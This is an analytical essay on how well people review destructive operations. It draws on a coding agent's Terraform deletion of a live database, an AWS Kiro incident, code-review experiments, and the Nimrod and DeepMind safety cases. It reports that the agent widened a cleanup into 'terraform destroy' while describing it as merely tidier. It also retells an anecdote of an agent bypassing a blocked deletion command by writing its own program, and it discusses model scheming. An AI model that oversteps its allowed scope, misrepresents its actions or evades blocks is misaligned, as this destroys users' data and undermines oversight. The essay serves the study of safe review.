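The owner told Rootly that he had the agent in "skip-permissions mode" when it applied the first plan, so it did not wait for his consent to that command. Neither account mentions a change of mode before the deletion, and he writes that he turned off automatic execution only afterwards. In his timeline, he attributes the loss to a Terraform "auto-approve" command. Terraform normally prints a destroy preview and waits for the user to type "yes", but with automatic approval it starts right after printing the preview.

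Probably neither the agent nor Terraform paused for confirmation. Grigorev could have intervened, but the deletion would go ahead if he did nothing, whereas with an approval gate the operation waits if nobody answers. He recalls thinking "Let's nuke it", but it is unclear from his accounts whether he typed his agreement in the conversation.

Grigorev writes that he let the agent run the first plan and apply it "instead of going through the plan manually". He doesn't say whether he saw or read a preview of the deletion. He writes that he had treated planning, applying and destroying as work he could delegate, and that this removed the last safety layer. Most likely, he didn't examine the list of what would be deleted.

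### What a full listing would have revealed

If the agent had stopped and shown Grigorev only the command, he would have read `terraform destroy`. That text is the same whether the state file describes the duplicates or the live platform, so reading it carefully would not have helped him tell which the command would destroy.

Terraform's own confirmation prompt would have added little. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the prompt warns that Terraform will destroy all the managed infrastructure and that "There is no undo" before it removes four practice resources. The warning would have been equally true of deleting the duplicates, so a person expecting that operation would also expect the message, as with Citibank's payment warning.

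A complete preview would have listed the live database, but Grigorev might not have recognised it as live. Terraform labels each object with its name in the configuration. The duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so a duplicate database and the live one would have had the same label. The preview would also have included the identifiers that AWS assigns, which differ, but few people memorise them.

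Because Grigorev expected to delete duplicates, he could explain a familiar name on the list. He told Rootly he was confident that the cleanup would not touch production. The line listing a database for deletion would have fitted that belief if the interrupted run had created a second database, but otherwise it should have alarmed him. He does not say which resources the run had created.

The number of deletions would have been a better clue. The first preview listed about a hundred resources to create, most of them presumably copies of the existing platform, so a preview for deleting the real platform would probably have been nearly as long. A preview for deleting only the remaining duplicates would have been shorter, because the interrupted run had created only some of those resources and the agent had already deleted some of the duplicates. Grigorev had noticed the earlier mistake from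 the number of resources to be created, in time to stop part of it. This is the best reason to think that a pause with a full preview would have saved the database.

The owner knew that the new website needed five or six resources, but to judge a long list of deletions, he needed to know just as clearly how many duplicates remained. According to the interview, he had asked the agent for a list before it deleted anything with the AWS tool. Comparing the identifiers on that list with those in the destroy preview would have exposed the error even if the labels matched. The agent's switch to `terraform destroy` changed the scope of the deletion from the resources on a list to everything in the state file, although the agent presented it as a tidier way to do the same job.

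Even if he had read the database line correctly, he might not have realized how bad the deletion would be. AWS makes the automated snapshots itself, so Terraform doesn't list them as separate objects to delete. At most, the preview would have included a backup setting among the database's many attributes. Someone who believed that last night's snapshot would survive could approve deleting a real database much more readily.

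### Saved plans and deletion protection

HashiCorp calls Terraform's default preview speculative because it describes an effect without preparing to carry it out. Agunbiade, whose employer Gruntwork sells tools for this workflow, recommends attaching the preview to a proposed edit for colleagues to review, and having an automated system apply the edit after they accept it.

To make sure that Terraform runs the plan a reviewer saw, an engineer can save the plan to a file, print it in readable form for the reviewer, and have Terraform apply that file. The same principle can tie a person's approval to the exact action an AI agent takes.

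If Grigorev had saved a destroy plan before the agent unpacked the archive, the plan would have listed only the duplicates, and applying it could not have deleted the live platform. A plan saved after the agent had replaced the state file would have listed the live platform, and Terraform would have deleted it if he had approved the plan thinking it listed the duplicates. Saving a plan prevents it from changing between review and execution, but doesn't prevent the reviewer from misunderstanding what it lists.

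Terraform can also convert a saved plan into a machine-readable format. In HashiCorp's example, the entry for a replacement lists "delete" and "create" as its actions and gives Terraform's inability to update the object as the reason. A short script could find the orders database in the invented preview and block the plan, even if the approver had overlooked the database. In a planned cleanup, flagging every deletion would give the approver no new information, so the script would need a list of objects that nobody should delete.

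Deletion protection puts that restriction on the object itself. After the incident, Grigorev enabled it in both Terraform and AWS. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting blocks any plan that would delete the marked object, including a plan to replace it. The AWS setting blocks deletion requests from any tool.

Either setting could have saved the database despite its owner's mistake about the state file, because neither depends on his understanding or on anyone reading the preview. An engineer who removes the database's whole entry from the configuration also removes the Terraform setting, but the AWS setting stays in place.

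Someone with the right permission can remove both settings with an explicit command. Grigorev concedes this and values them mainly for the friction they add. He also told Rootly about a post he had seen in which a coding agent, blocked from using a deletion command, wrote a small program that did the same thing. The anecdote is second-hand, but it illustrates why he concludes that an agent should have no access to production.

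He has not gone that far himself. He moved the new website into a separate Terraform project but kept both projects in one AWS account, because a second account would mean extra work for one person. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. This makes it far more likely that someone will read the list, but he is the same person who misjudged the state file in February. He told Rootly that he probably still has too much confidence in his Terraform skills.

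His new backups do not depend on that judgement. He exports copies to storage that Terraform does not manage, and a nightly job restores a backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. Like Atlassian's soft deletion, these backups make a mistake that reviewers miss much less damaging, but they do not help reviewers catch more mistakes.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

A less well-documented incident at AWS in December 2025 also involved an agent and a deletion. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that the engineers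 had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. It said no customer had inquired about the interruption and the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual action. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

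The two accounts of the December incident are mostly compatible. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and an agent acting with those permissions could bypass the usual second approval. In its published reply, Amazon does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. Its comparison with manual work is accurate about the permissions, but an engineer working by hand would have had to decide to delete the environment.

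Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. Neither side explains whether the engineer approved such a request, had turned the requests off, or saw any preview. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well people review plans, but much better evidence that broad permissions can remove the review altogether. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

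### How closely people read previews

No published study appears to measure how closely people read previews of infrastructure changes, or how often they notice a harmful line in one. The closest field data are on proposed edits to infrastructure files. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) analysed 349,156 sets of these edits, opened in public GitHub projects between January 2025 and May 2026.

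They used language models to label what 231,151 of these change sets did. An estimated 8.5% of the human-written ones deleted a resource that holds data or forced its replacement, or might have done so. This estimate is shaky because the sample used to validate the labels contained only three such cases. It still suggests that destructive edits are a regular part of the work, most of them presumably intended.

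Project members merged, or accepted, 91.8% of the human change sets that removed resources and 86.8% of those that created new infrastructure. There is no sign here that reviewers were stricter with removals, though removals may have been easier to judge. These figures also don't show that reviewers miss harmful removals, because by the formula given earlier, an approval rate of 91.8% limits the catch rate only if more than 8.2% of the removals were harmful.

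Maintainers had clearly rejected only about 5% of the human-written change sets that project members closed without merging. The reason was unclear for another 42%, so the true share could be considerably higher. Others were never meant to be merged or had been replaced by a newer version. A merge doesn't prove that a second person read the changes, because authors can merge their own work on many projects and the data don't record whether anyone opened a preview.

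The amount that reviewers have to read is growing. Change sets that developers submitted under their own names but that contained traces of an AI agent had a median of 302 changed lines in eight files, compared with 71 lines in four files for human-written ones. The number of change sets involving agents rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026. Barrak and colleagues did not measure how long reviewers spent on them.

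Spacelift's *2026 Infrastructure Automation Report* (2026) surveyed over 400 infrastructure decision makers and found that 76% were willing to apply AI-generated Terraform code to production with little or no scrutiny. Spacelift sells software for controlling such changes, so it has an interest in the finding, and what managers say they would accept doesn't show what engineers read. Researchers could measure a catch rate directly by planting a harmful line, such as the replacement of the orders database, in previews that engineers believe are real and counting how many engineers reject the plan.

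## Experiments with planted defects in code review

Researchers have tested reviewers of ordinary code by planting errors in a change set, giving it to software developers to review, and recording who finds them. Infrastructure previews have not yet been tested this way. Reviewing code resembles approving a plan, since the reviewer reads a series of proposed edits that someone else prepared and decides whether anything is wrong with them.

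In these experiments, many people review the same change set, and the catch rate is the share of them who point out a given defect. An organisation would instead calculate its catch rate from a few people reviewing many change sets.

### Moving a defect from the first file to the last

Review tools such as GitHub list the files in a change set alphabetically, so a file's name determines how soon a reviewer reaches it. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether this order affects what reviewers find. They wrote a change set of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted one defect in each of two files.

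The first defect was in a function that sets customers' discounts. According to the comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The second was in a function that calculates shipping costs, with separate branches for several countries. In Java, a `break` statement normally ends such a branch. The branch for the United Kingdom had none, so after raising the cost by 27%, the program continued into the branch for all remaining countries and doubled the result.

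The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to see either the discount file first and the shipping file last, or the reverse. They told participants only to review the code as they normally would.

| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

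Moving the discount file to the end cut the catch rate by 25 percentage points, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.011). Fregnan and colleagues describe it as 64% lower odds. Odds are the ratio of people who found the defect to people who missed it, which was 18 to 32 when the file came last and 34 to 22 in the other group. The 64% therefore sounds larger than the relative fall in the catch rate, which was about two fifths.

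The nine-point drop for the missing `break` was not significant, but position may still have had an effect. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 10-point rise to a 28-point fall, which includes the fall for the discount rule.

The researchers suggest that finding the wrong discount takes more thought than finding the missing `break`. A reviewer has to read the comment, remember it and compare it with the code to find the wrong discount, while a missing `break` stands out as a familiar pattern. One participant who found the missing `break` had learned to check every such branch after overlooking the same mistake before. The explanation is plausible, but the difference between the two position effects could be due to chance.

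Of the 106 participants, 30 found neither defect, 50 found one and 26 found both. If participants had rejected the change set whenever they found a defect, 76 (72%) would have rejected it. But 50 of those would have told the author about only one defect, and the other would have remained in the corrected version.

Participants who found one defect were about as likely to find the other as those who missed the first, so a careless minority does not account for the misses. The researchers had also excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review, though such people still approve requests at working approval gates.

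### Viewing times and what participants believed

The review software recorded which files were on the screen. The first file was visible for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09 minutes, and the difference was significant in both groups. Time on screen is only a rough guide to reading, since the first file may stay visible while a participant gets started.

Bacchelli (2022), a member of the research team, presented figures from an earlier study in which reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next file in order. The position effect therefore arose even though many reviewers probably read the files out of order.

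After the review, Fregnan and colleagues showed participants both defects and asked whether position had affected their result. For the discount rule, 72.6% said it had not, and 76.4% said the same for the missing `break`. The researchers call this a mismatch between what developers believe and what happens.

A fall of 25 points can arise if position changes the outcome for only a quarter of reviewers, so the other three quarters may be right that it made no difference to them. But reviewers who have seen the files in only one order can't know whether position affected them, so an organisation will learn little by asking its approvers whether long lists affect their judgement.

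The same research team looked at 219,476 change sets from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. People had left review comments on only 26,685 of them. Among change sets with up to ten files, files listed later received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained only tests.

The correlation was weak (about −0.2), and a comment does not always mean that the reviewer found a defect. Reviewers may also mention a problem that recurs in several files only the first time they see it, which happened in eight of 100 change sets that the team checked by hand. The experiment is better evidence because it moved the same defect between positions, but the GitHub data make it less likely that the effect occurs only in an artificial task.

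### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers may also miss a defect because they are judging the code for something else. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 participants a 160-line code change that let users register for a web service. The code had two security defects. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if a database operation failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can defeat.

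One group reviewed the code without special instructions. A second group was told that the researchers were interested in security issues. The other two groups were told the same and were also given a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general questions, and the other's had seven questions chosen to fit this change set.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
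|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with 22-question checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with 7-question checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Reviewers given a short instruction were three times as likely to find at least one of the defects. Of the 117 who received it, 84 (72%) did so, compared with 8 of the 33 who did not (24%). Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is again a ratio of odds.

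Some uninstructed reviewers said they had concentrated on things like structure and readability. Three said that finding the weak algorithm was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Reviewers at Atlassian had a similarly narrow focus, checking how the deletion script called the API but not what the identifiers referred to.

The experiment does not show how many false alarms the instruction causes, because every participant received the defective code and there was no harmless change set on which to measure a false rejection rate. The researchers credited reviewers only with defects they identified, so general suspicion alone would not have raised the catch rate, but it could have led reviewers to object to more harmless lines. Participants also received the instruction only once, and it might have less effect on someone who reads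 it above every request.

### Why the checklists added so little

The 22-question checklist included a question about each of the two defects. Participants had to answer every question or mark it irrelevant, and the software warned them if they left any out. They still found no more defects than reviewers who had only the instruction.

Length does not seem to be the main reason, because the seven-question version did no better in the statistical analysis. The participants' comments suggest that some lacked the necessary knowledge. A question about an algorithm's strength helps a reviewer who overlooked the algorithm only if she knows that MD5 is weak. One participant had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. Fifteen who did find the defect said they had known about the weakness anyway. A few participants ignored the checklist or read it only after their review.

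Of the 76 reviewers with a checklist, 32 thought it had helped. Some went back to the code after reading a checklist question and found the password in the log. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit of this kind. For the password defect, the confidence interval for the odds of detection with the longer checklist runs from less than half to almost four times the odds with the instruction alone.

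A much smaller experiment gives no more support for checklists. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, planted 18 errors in 156 lines of Java and asked 20 computer science students to find them, ten with a checklist and ten without. They report that students with a checklist found about 35% of the errors and those without one found 43%, and that the difference was not significant.

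Those percentages are averages over hypothetical teams of one to four students, so the first student in each group counts as much as four others together. Akinola and Osofisan also list the individual scores, which average 33% with the checklist and 46% without it. A t-test on all 20 scores gives a p-value of about 0.005, so by this measure the students with a checklist did clearly worse. They may have looked for the kinds of error on the list and neglected others, a weakness of checklists that Akinola and Osofisan mention. The experiment had only ten students in each group and a single program, so it would be rash to generalise.

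The magazine Horizons reported a more favourable finding from *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022), a University of Zurich study with 70 participants. It said the study showed that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. Research on code review usually defines efficiency as the number of defects found per hour and effectiveness as the share of defects found. A checklist could therefore save time without increasing the share of defects found, and that share matters more for a destructive operation.

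### Defects spread over several places

Reviewers can find some defects only by combining information from different parts of a change set. Suppose an edit to one file reduces how long a company keeps its backups from 30 days to one, and an edit to another makes a cleanup job delete customer records each week. Either edit might be reasonable alone, but with both in place, the company can recover a wrongly deleted record only if someone notices within a day.

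In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, each review one small and two larger change sets with planted defects. Participants took a median of 84 minutes in total. The researchers also measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while processing something else, in 45 of the participants. Such tests alternate items to remember with small tasks, then count how many items the person recalls.

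Participants with greater working memory capacity found more of the defects spread over several places. The association was moderate for these defects and almost absent for other kinds. This is consistent with reviewers having to remember the first part of such a defect when they reach the second, though people with better working memory may also differ in other ways. Baum and colleagues consider the results reassuring for most reviews, since people with average working memory can still find many defects.

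This is less reassuring for plans, because two steps that are dangerous only in combination may have dozens of unrelated steps between them. Placing related steps next to each other should reduce how much reviewers have to remember. Baum and colleagues tested this on code by changing the order of the edits, but they had too few participants, and the results were inconclusive.

### The size of the change set

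The same experiment provides the best evidence here on how the size of a change affects review. Reviewers found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change set than in the larger ones. The larger change sets were also more complex, so the number of lines alone may not explain the difference.

In records of ordinary reviews, counting reported defects can make reviewers seem to do better on larger change sets. Baum and colleagues discuss an analysis of open-source projects in which reviewers found more defects in larger change sets. Larger change sets usually contain more defects, so the number found can rise while the catch rate falls. If a 50-line change set contains one defect and reviewers catch 60% of defects, they find 0.6 defects on average and miss 0.4. If a 500-line change set contains ten and they catch 30%, they find three on average and miss seven.

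The benefit of dividing the same edits into smaller groups is less clear. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines in seven files, with three planted defects. Half received a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code as one change set, and half received the two parts separately.

Those who reviewed the parts separately reported fewer problems that did not exist. The paper presents this as its main result and does not claim a higher catch rate. Fewer false alarms would still be useful at an approval gate, where each one delays harmless work. But dividing a plan between approvers is risky, because if one reviews the step that shortens the backup period and another reviews the deletion, neither has all the information needed to see the danger.

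### Review when AI tools write most of the code

Each participant in the experiments received at most a few hundred lines and had no further requests waiting. Reviewers at companies that use AI tools heavily now work under different conditions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged change sets per engineer within twelve months. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

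The average active developer submitted 21.2 change sets a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of this rise would have happened without the AI tools. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output, allowed for company-wide trends, and estimated that the tools raised output by a factor of about 1.5. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of change sets as written by AI.

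| Measure | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median changed lines per change set | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many change sets but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Of every 100 change sets before the increase, roughly 11 had not been reviewed by a person. After the increase, there were 310 change sets for every earlier 100, and roughly 99 of them had not been reviewed by a person.

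A smaller share of the remaining human reviews also included comments. The median reviewer commented on about three change sets a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment about doubled. Reviewers may approve a change silently after reading it carefully and finding no problems, so these figures do not prove that they stopped reading. The figures are what one would expect if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful work and approved the rest quickly.

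### What merge and revert rates leave out

The share of change sets that the company merged fell slightly, as did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change set. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that neither figure measures incidents, undetected defects or code that will be hard to maintain.

The merge rate is an approval rate, so when defects are rare, it hardly changes if the catch rate falls. It also depends on authors, who may abandon a change set before anyone rejects it.

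The revert rate is a more relevant measure because it reflects problems that appear after approval, but it is not very sensitive either. Suppose 2% of change sets are harmful, the catch rate falls from 50% to 30%, and developers revert a quarter of the harmful change sets that pass. Reverts of harmful change sets would then rise from 0.25% to 0.35% of all submissions. That is one more revert per thousand change sets, which could easily go unnoticed among reverts made for other reasons.

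Developers often repair a defect with a new edit instead of undoing the old one. At the company, the number of bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all change sets. He and colleagues cite this growth as a sign that developers were doing real work, not just submitting trivial edits to meet the target, but it is also consistent with an increase in defects. They could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change set with a bug fix than with a new feature.

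Reverting a destructive change may not repair anything. If an approved edit to an infrastructure file deletes a database, reverting the edit restores the file, and the infrastructure tool may then create a new, empty database. A record of the revert would not show how much data the company had lost.

### Whether reviewers treat AI-written code differently

People at this company did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared change sets by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were equally likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The decline in review therefore seems to have come from the total volume of work rather than from greater trust in AI.

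Data from other projects are mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that change sets from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although projects merged the agents' work faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most change sets written jointly by people and AI received no explicit review before open-source projects closed them. Among these, work from contributors who did not own the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members, while the reverse is usually true of purely human contributions.

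*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the change sets without traces of AI. The review rate for change sets with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

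These four sources describe how often people reviewed or commented on code, and none of them used planted defects. From their data, it is likely that many change sets now get less human attention, but the data don't show how far the catch rate has fallen or whether automated reviewers make up for the loss.

### From a faulty line of code to a deletion in a preview

An approver can recognise a deletion in a preview more easily than a reviewer can recognise a wrong discount rule, because the preview labels the deletion and software can highlight it or move it to the top. A labelled deletion is similar to the missing `break`, which experienced reviewers spot as a pattern.

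But a missing `break` is usually a mistake, whereas most deletions are intended. An approver who notices a deletion can't tell from the line whether that particular object should go. She has to compare the line with the original request and find out who still uses the object. Finding the error in the discount rule code required a similar comparison, and at best 61% of reviewers found it, even though the correct rule was printed directly above the code. At an approval gate, the equivalent information may be in another team's records or known only to a colleague.

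The catch rates from code review therefore probably underestimate how often approvers notice a deletion, and may overestimate how often they judge it correctly. Other differences also make the percentages a poor guide to real approvals. Every change set in these experiments contained defects, and the participants were volunteers who knew that researchers would examine their work, both of which would tend to raise catch rates. But the participants were also reviewing unfamiliar code, which may have lowered their catch rates, while approvers often know the systems they manage.

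The comparisons between groups carry over better, because both groups worked under the same conditions. Position should matter most when the approver has to judge every item, as in a planned cleanup of 412 folders. If only one of 100 changes is a deletion, a simple search finds it anywhere in the list. Fregnan and colleagues' experiment had only five files, so it gives no estimate of the effect of position in a list of hundreds. Size is also a growing concern, because Barrak and colleagues found that infrastructure change sets with traces of AI were typically much longer than human-written ones.

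The effect of the security instruction suggests that approvers need to know which danger to look for. Asking them "Does anything on this list hold data that customers still use?" would direct their attention to a particular error, whereas "Approve these changes?" does not. An organisation can ask such a question only about dangers it has thought of, and the approver must be able to find the answer.

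A reviewer must also recognise what she doesn't know. When Grigorev lost his course platform's database, he did not know that deleting it would also delete its automatic backups. Asking him whether the backups would survive might have prompted him to look this up, as a checklist question led three of Braz and colleagues' participants to search for information about MD5. But if he had felt sure they would survive, he could have answered "yes" and carried on, like the reviewer who considered MD5 and judged it a good choice.

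## How closely safety cases are read before they are accepted

People and programs that propose an operation often give the approver a reason to accept it. Grigorev's coding agent, for example, proposed `terraform destroy` as a tidier way to remove the duplicates. A safety case is a far more elaborate justification, which uses evidence to argue that a whole system is safe enough to use. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need one before they can enter service.

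Suppose the administrator who approves the Sunday list of old folders wants the job to delete them without waiting for her approval. In her safety case, she claims that the job can run unattended without losing data the company needs. She supports this with three other claims, each with its own evidence.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The job selects only folders that no employee has opened for a year. | In a test on 500 folders with known histories, it made no mistakes. |
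| Staff can recover a folder after a mistaken deletion. | An engineer restored ten test folders from an archive that keeps them for 30 days. |
| Owners hear about each deletion. | The mail log shows a notice to every owner last month. |

All of this can be true while the main claim is false. The payroll program reads one of the folders every January, but no employee opens it. The job deletes the folder in March, the owner knows nothing about the payroll program and ignores the notice, and the archive copy expires in April. An approver could check every line of the table without finding the problem, because the argument omits programs that use the folders.

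Different parties may accept a safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written for the UK's armed forces, makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks, because the operator understands the system. A regulator may add a further check. In practice, a contractor may write most of the document, and an independent adviser and a customer sign it. An AI company may both write the safety case for its own model and decide whether to accept it.

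### Two readers and three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined how much faulty reasoning three published safety cases contained. Two of them read the cases separately, marked reasoning they considered faulty, and then agreed on which marks were justified. They judged only the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe.

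The first case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second concerned safety across all European airspace under a unified air traffic organisation. The third supported the claim that a layer of Swiss clay could hold radioactive waste safely for ten million years.

| Safety case | Pages read | Reader A | Reader B | Marked by both | Distinct fallacies |
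|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Waste store | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last row adds up to two because the readers later decided that one of reader A's three marks was a mistake.

The first case contained a typical fallacy. The engineers claimed to have enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, and they gave four premises. Only one was relevant to validity. The other three stated that somebody had specified various parts of the training programme, which would be equally true of a bad programme. A reader checking whether each claim has support will see four premises and may move on.

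The two readers agreed on only four of 14 fallacies in the whole-airspace case and four of 29 in the vertical-separation case. Reader B found nothing wrong with the waste-store case, but reader A found two gaps in it that both readers later accepted.

### Estimating what both readers missed

The overlap between the defects two readers find can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

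In the whole-airspace case, reader B found four of the ten fallacies that reader A had found, or 40%. If reader B found the same share of all the fallacies, the eight that B marked are 40% of the total. Hence:

estimated total = 10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The two readers found 14 between them, so the estimate implies that both missed another six. It also implies that reader A caught 50% of the total and reader B caught 40%.

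A small change in the overlap would change these numbers considerably. With five shared fallacies instead of four, the estimate would have been 16, and with three, about 27. The method also assumes that reader B was equally likely to find the fallacies reader A found and the ones A missed. If some fallacies are obvious and others are subtle, both readers will find the obvious ones, so the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. If the readers have different strengths, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

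Judging by the counts, both effects seem to have occurred. Both readers marked the same two errors of composition, which means inferring that the whole airspace is safe because each region is, without considering handovers between controllers. But only reader A found the four irrelevant premises and the two omissions, while reader B found six cases of misleading language, of which A found only two. Fourteen fallacies are too few to tell which effect was stronger, so the figure of 20 is more an illustration of the method than a measurement.

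The method does not work for the vertical-separation case. The formula gives 15 × 18 / 4, or about 68 fallacies, but one faulty inference occurred 15 times in that document. Reader B marked every occurrence, while reader A marked the first few and chose to skip the rest, which the formula counts as overlooked. Counting the repeated inference as a single fallacy leaves 12 for reader A, four for reader B and one in common, which is too small an overlap to support an estimate.

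Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement between their two readers, who differed from ordinary approvers. Both readers expected to find fallacies, knew some logic, and had no deadline or sponsor waiting for a signature. They probably found more than someone reading a safety case to sign it would have. Two of the three cases were preliminary, so later drafts may have been better. The comparison still gives a good reason not to rely on one careful reader who reports no problems.

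### The Nimrod safety case

The people who signed the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, reviewed it much less closely than those two readers, who read the arguments.

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) describes fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

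Engineers had introduced the dangerous design in three steps, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The safety case was the best opportunity to find it. The defence company BAE Systems carried out its first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team did the third, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000.

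A safety case of this kind lists the hazards, how serious each one is, and what the engineers have done about it. According to the inquiry's summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems handed over its part with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These shares overlap because a hazard could have both labels. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, had both.

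At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and that QinetiQ and the ministry's team could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, many of them with only a vague recommendation of further work. QinetiQ's representative at the critical meeting had not been adequately briefed and asked no probing questions. QinetiQ later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and the ministry's team signed it off without reading them carefully.

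The gap was in the record, unlike the administrator's missing payroll program. Anyone who counted the open hazards on the list would have known that the work was unfinished, even without understanding the aircraft's fuel system. The signatories relied instead on a presentation by the company whose work they were supposed to check. QinetiQ's signature therefore added very little, just as a nurse adds little by confirming what her colleague has just told her.

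Reading the reports would not have been enough. The ministry's team assessed the outstanding hazards in the third phase and classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considers plainly wrong. He blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise. He thinks the team should have heeded the warning in November 2004, four months before the work ended, when a pipe of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod.

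Haddon-Cave concludes that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the accident. That is a judgement about what people would have done, and the evidence for the physical cause was also incomplete because most of the wreckage disappeared. BAE Systems told reporters that the cause would never finally be determined, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But the findings about who had read what do not depend on the cause of the fire, and in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems admitted failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised.

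There are signs that the Nimrod was not unique, although a single disaster can't show how often people sign safety cases unread. The Military Aviation Authority writes that safety cases for military aircraft were all too often just a store of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim. An approver would have to construct that argument themselves.

### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

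A recent review of an AI company's safety case gives an idea of how much work a thorough reading takes. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case in which they argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

The safety case makes two claims. The first is that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is running in) to cause severe harm. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, as tests on substitute tasks suggest. If both claims are right, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. But if a model could cause severe harm without great stealth, a low score on the stealth tests would no longer be reassuring.

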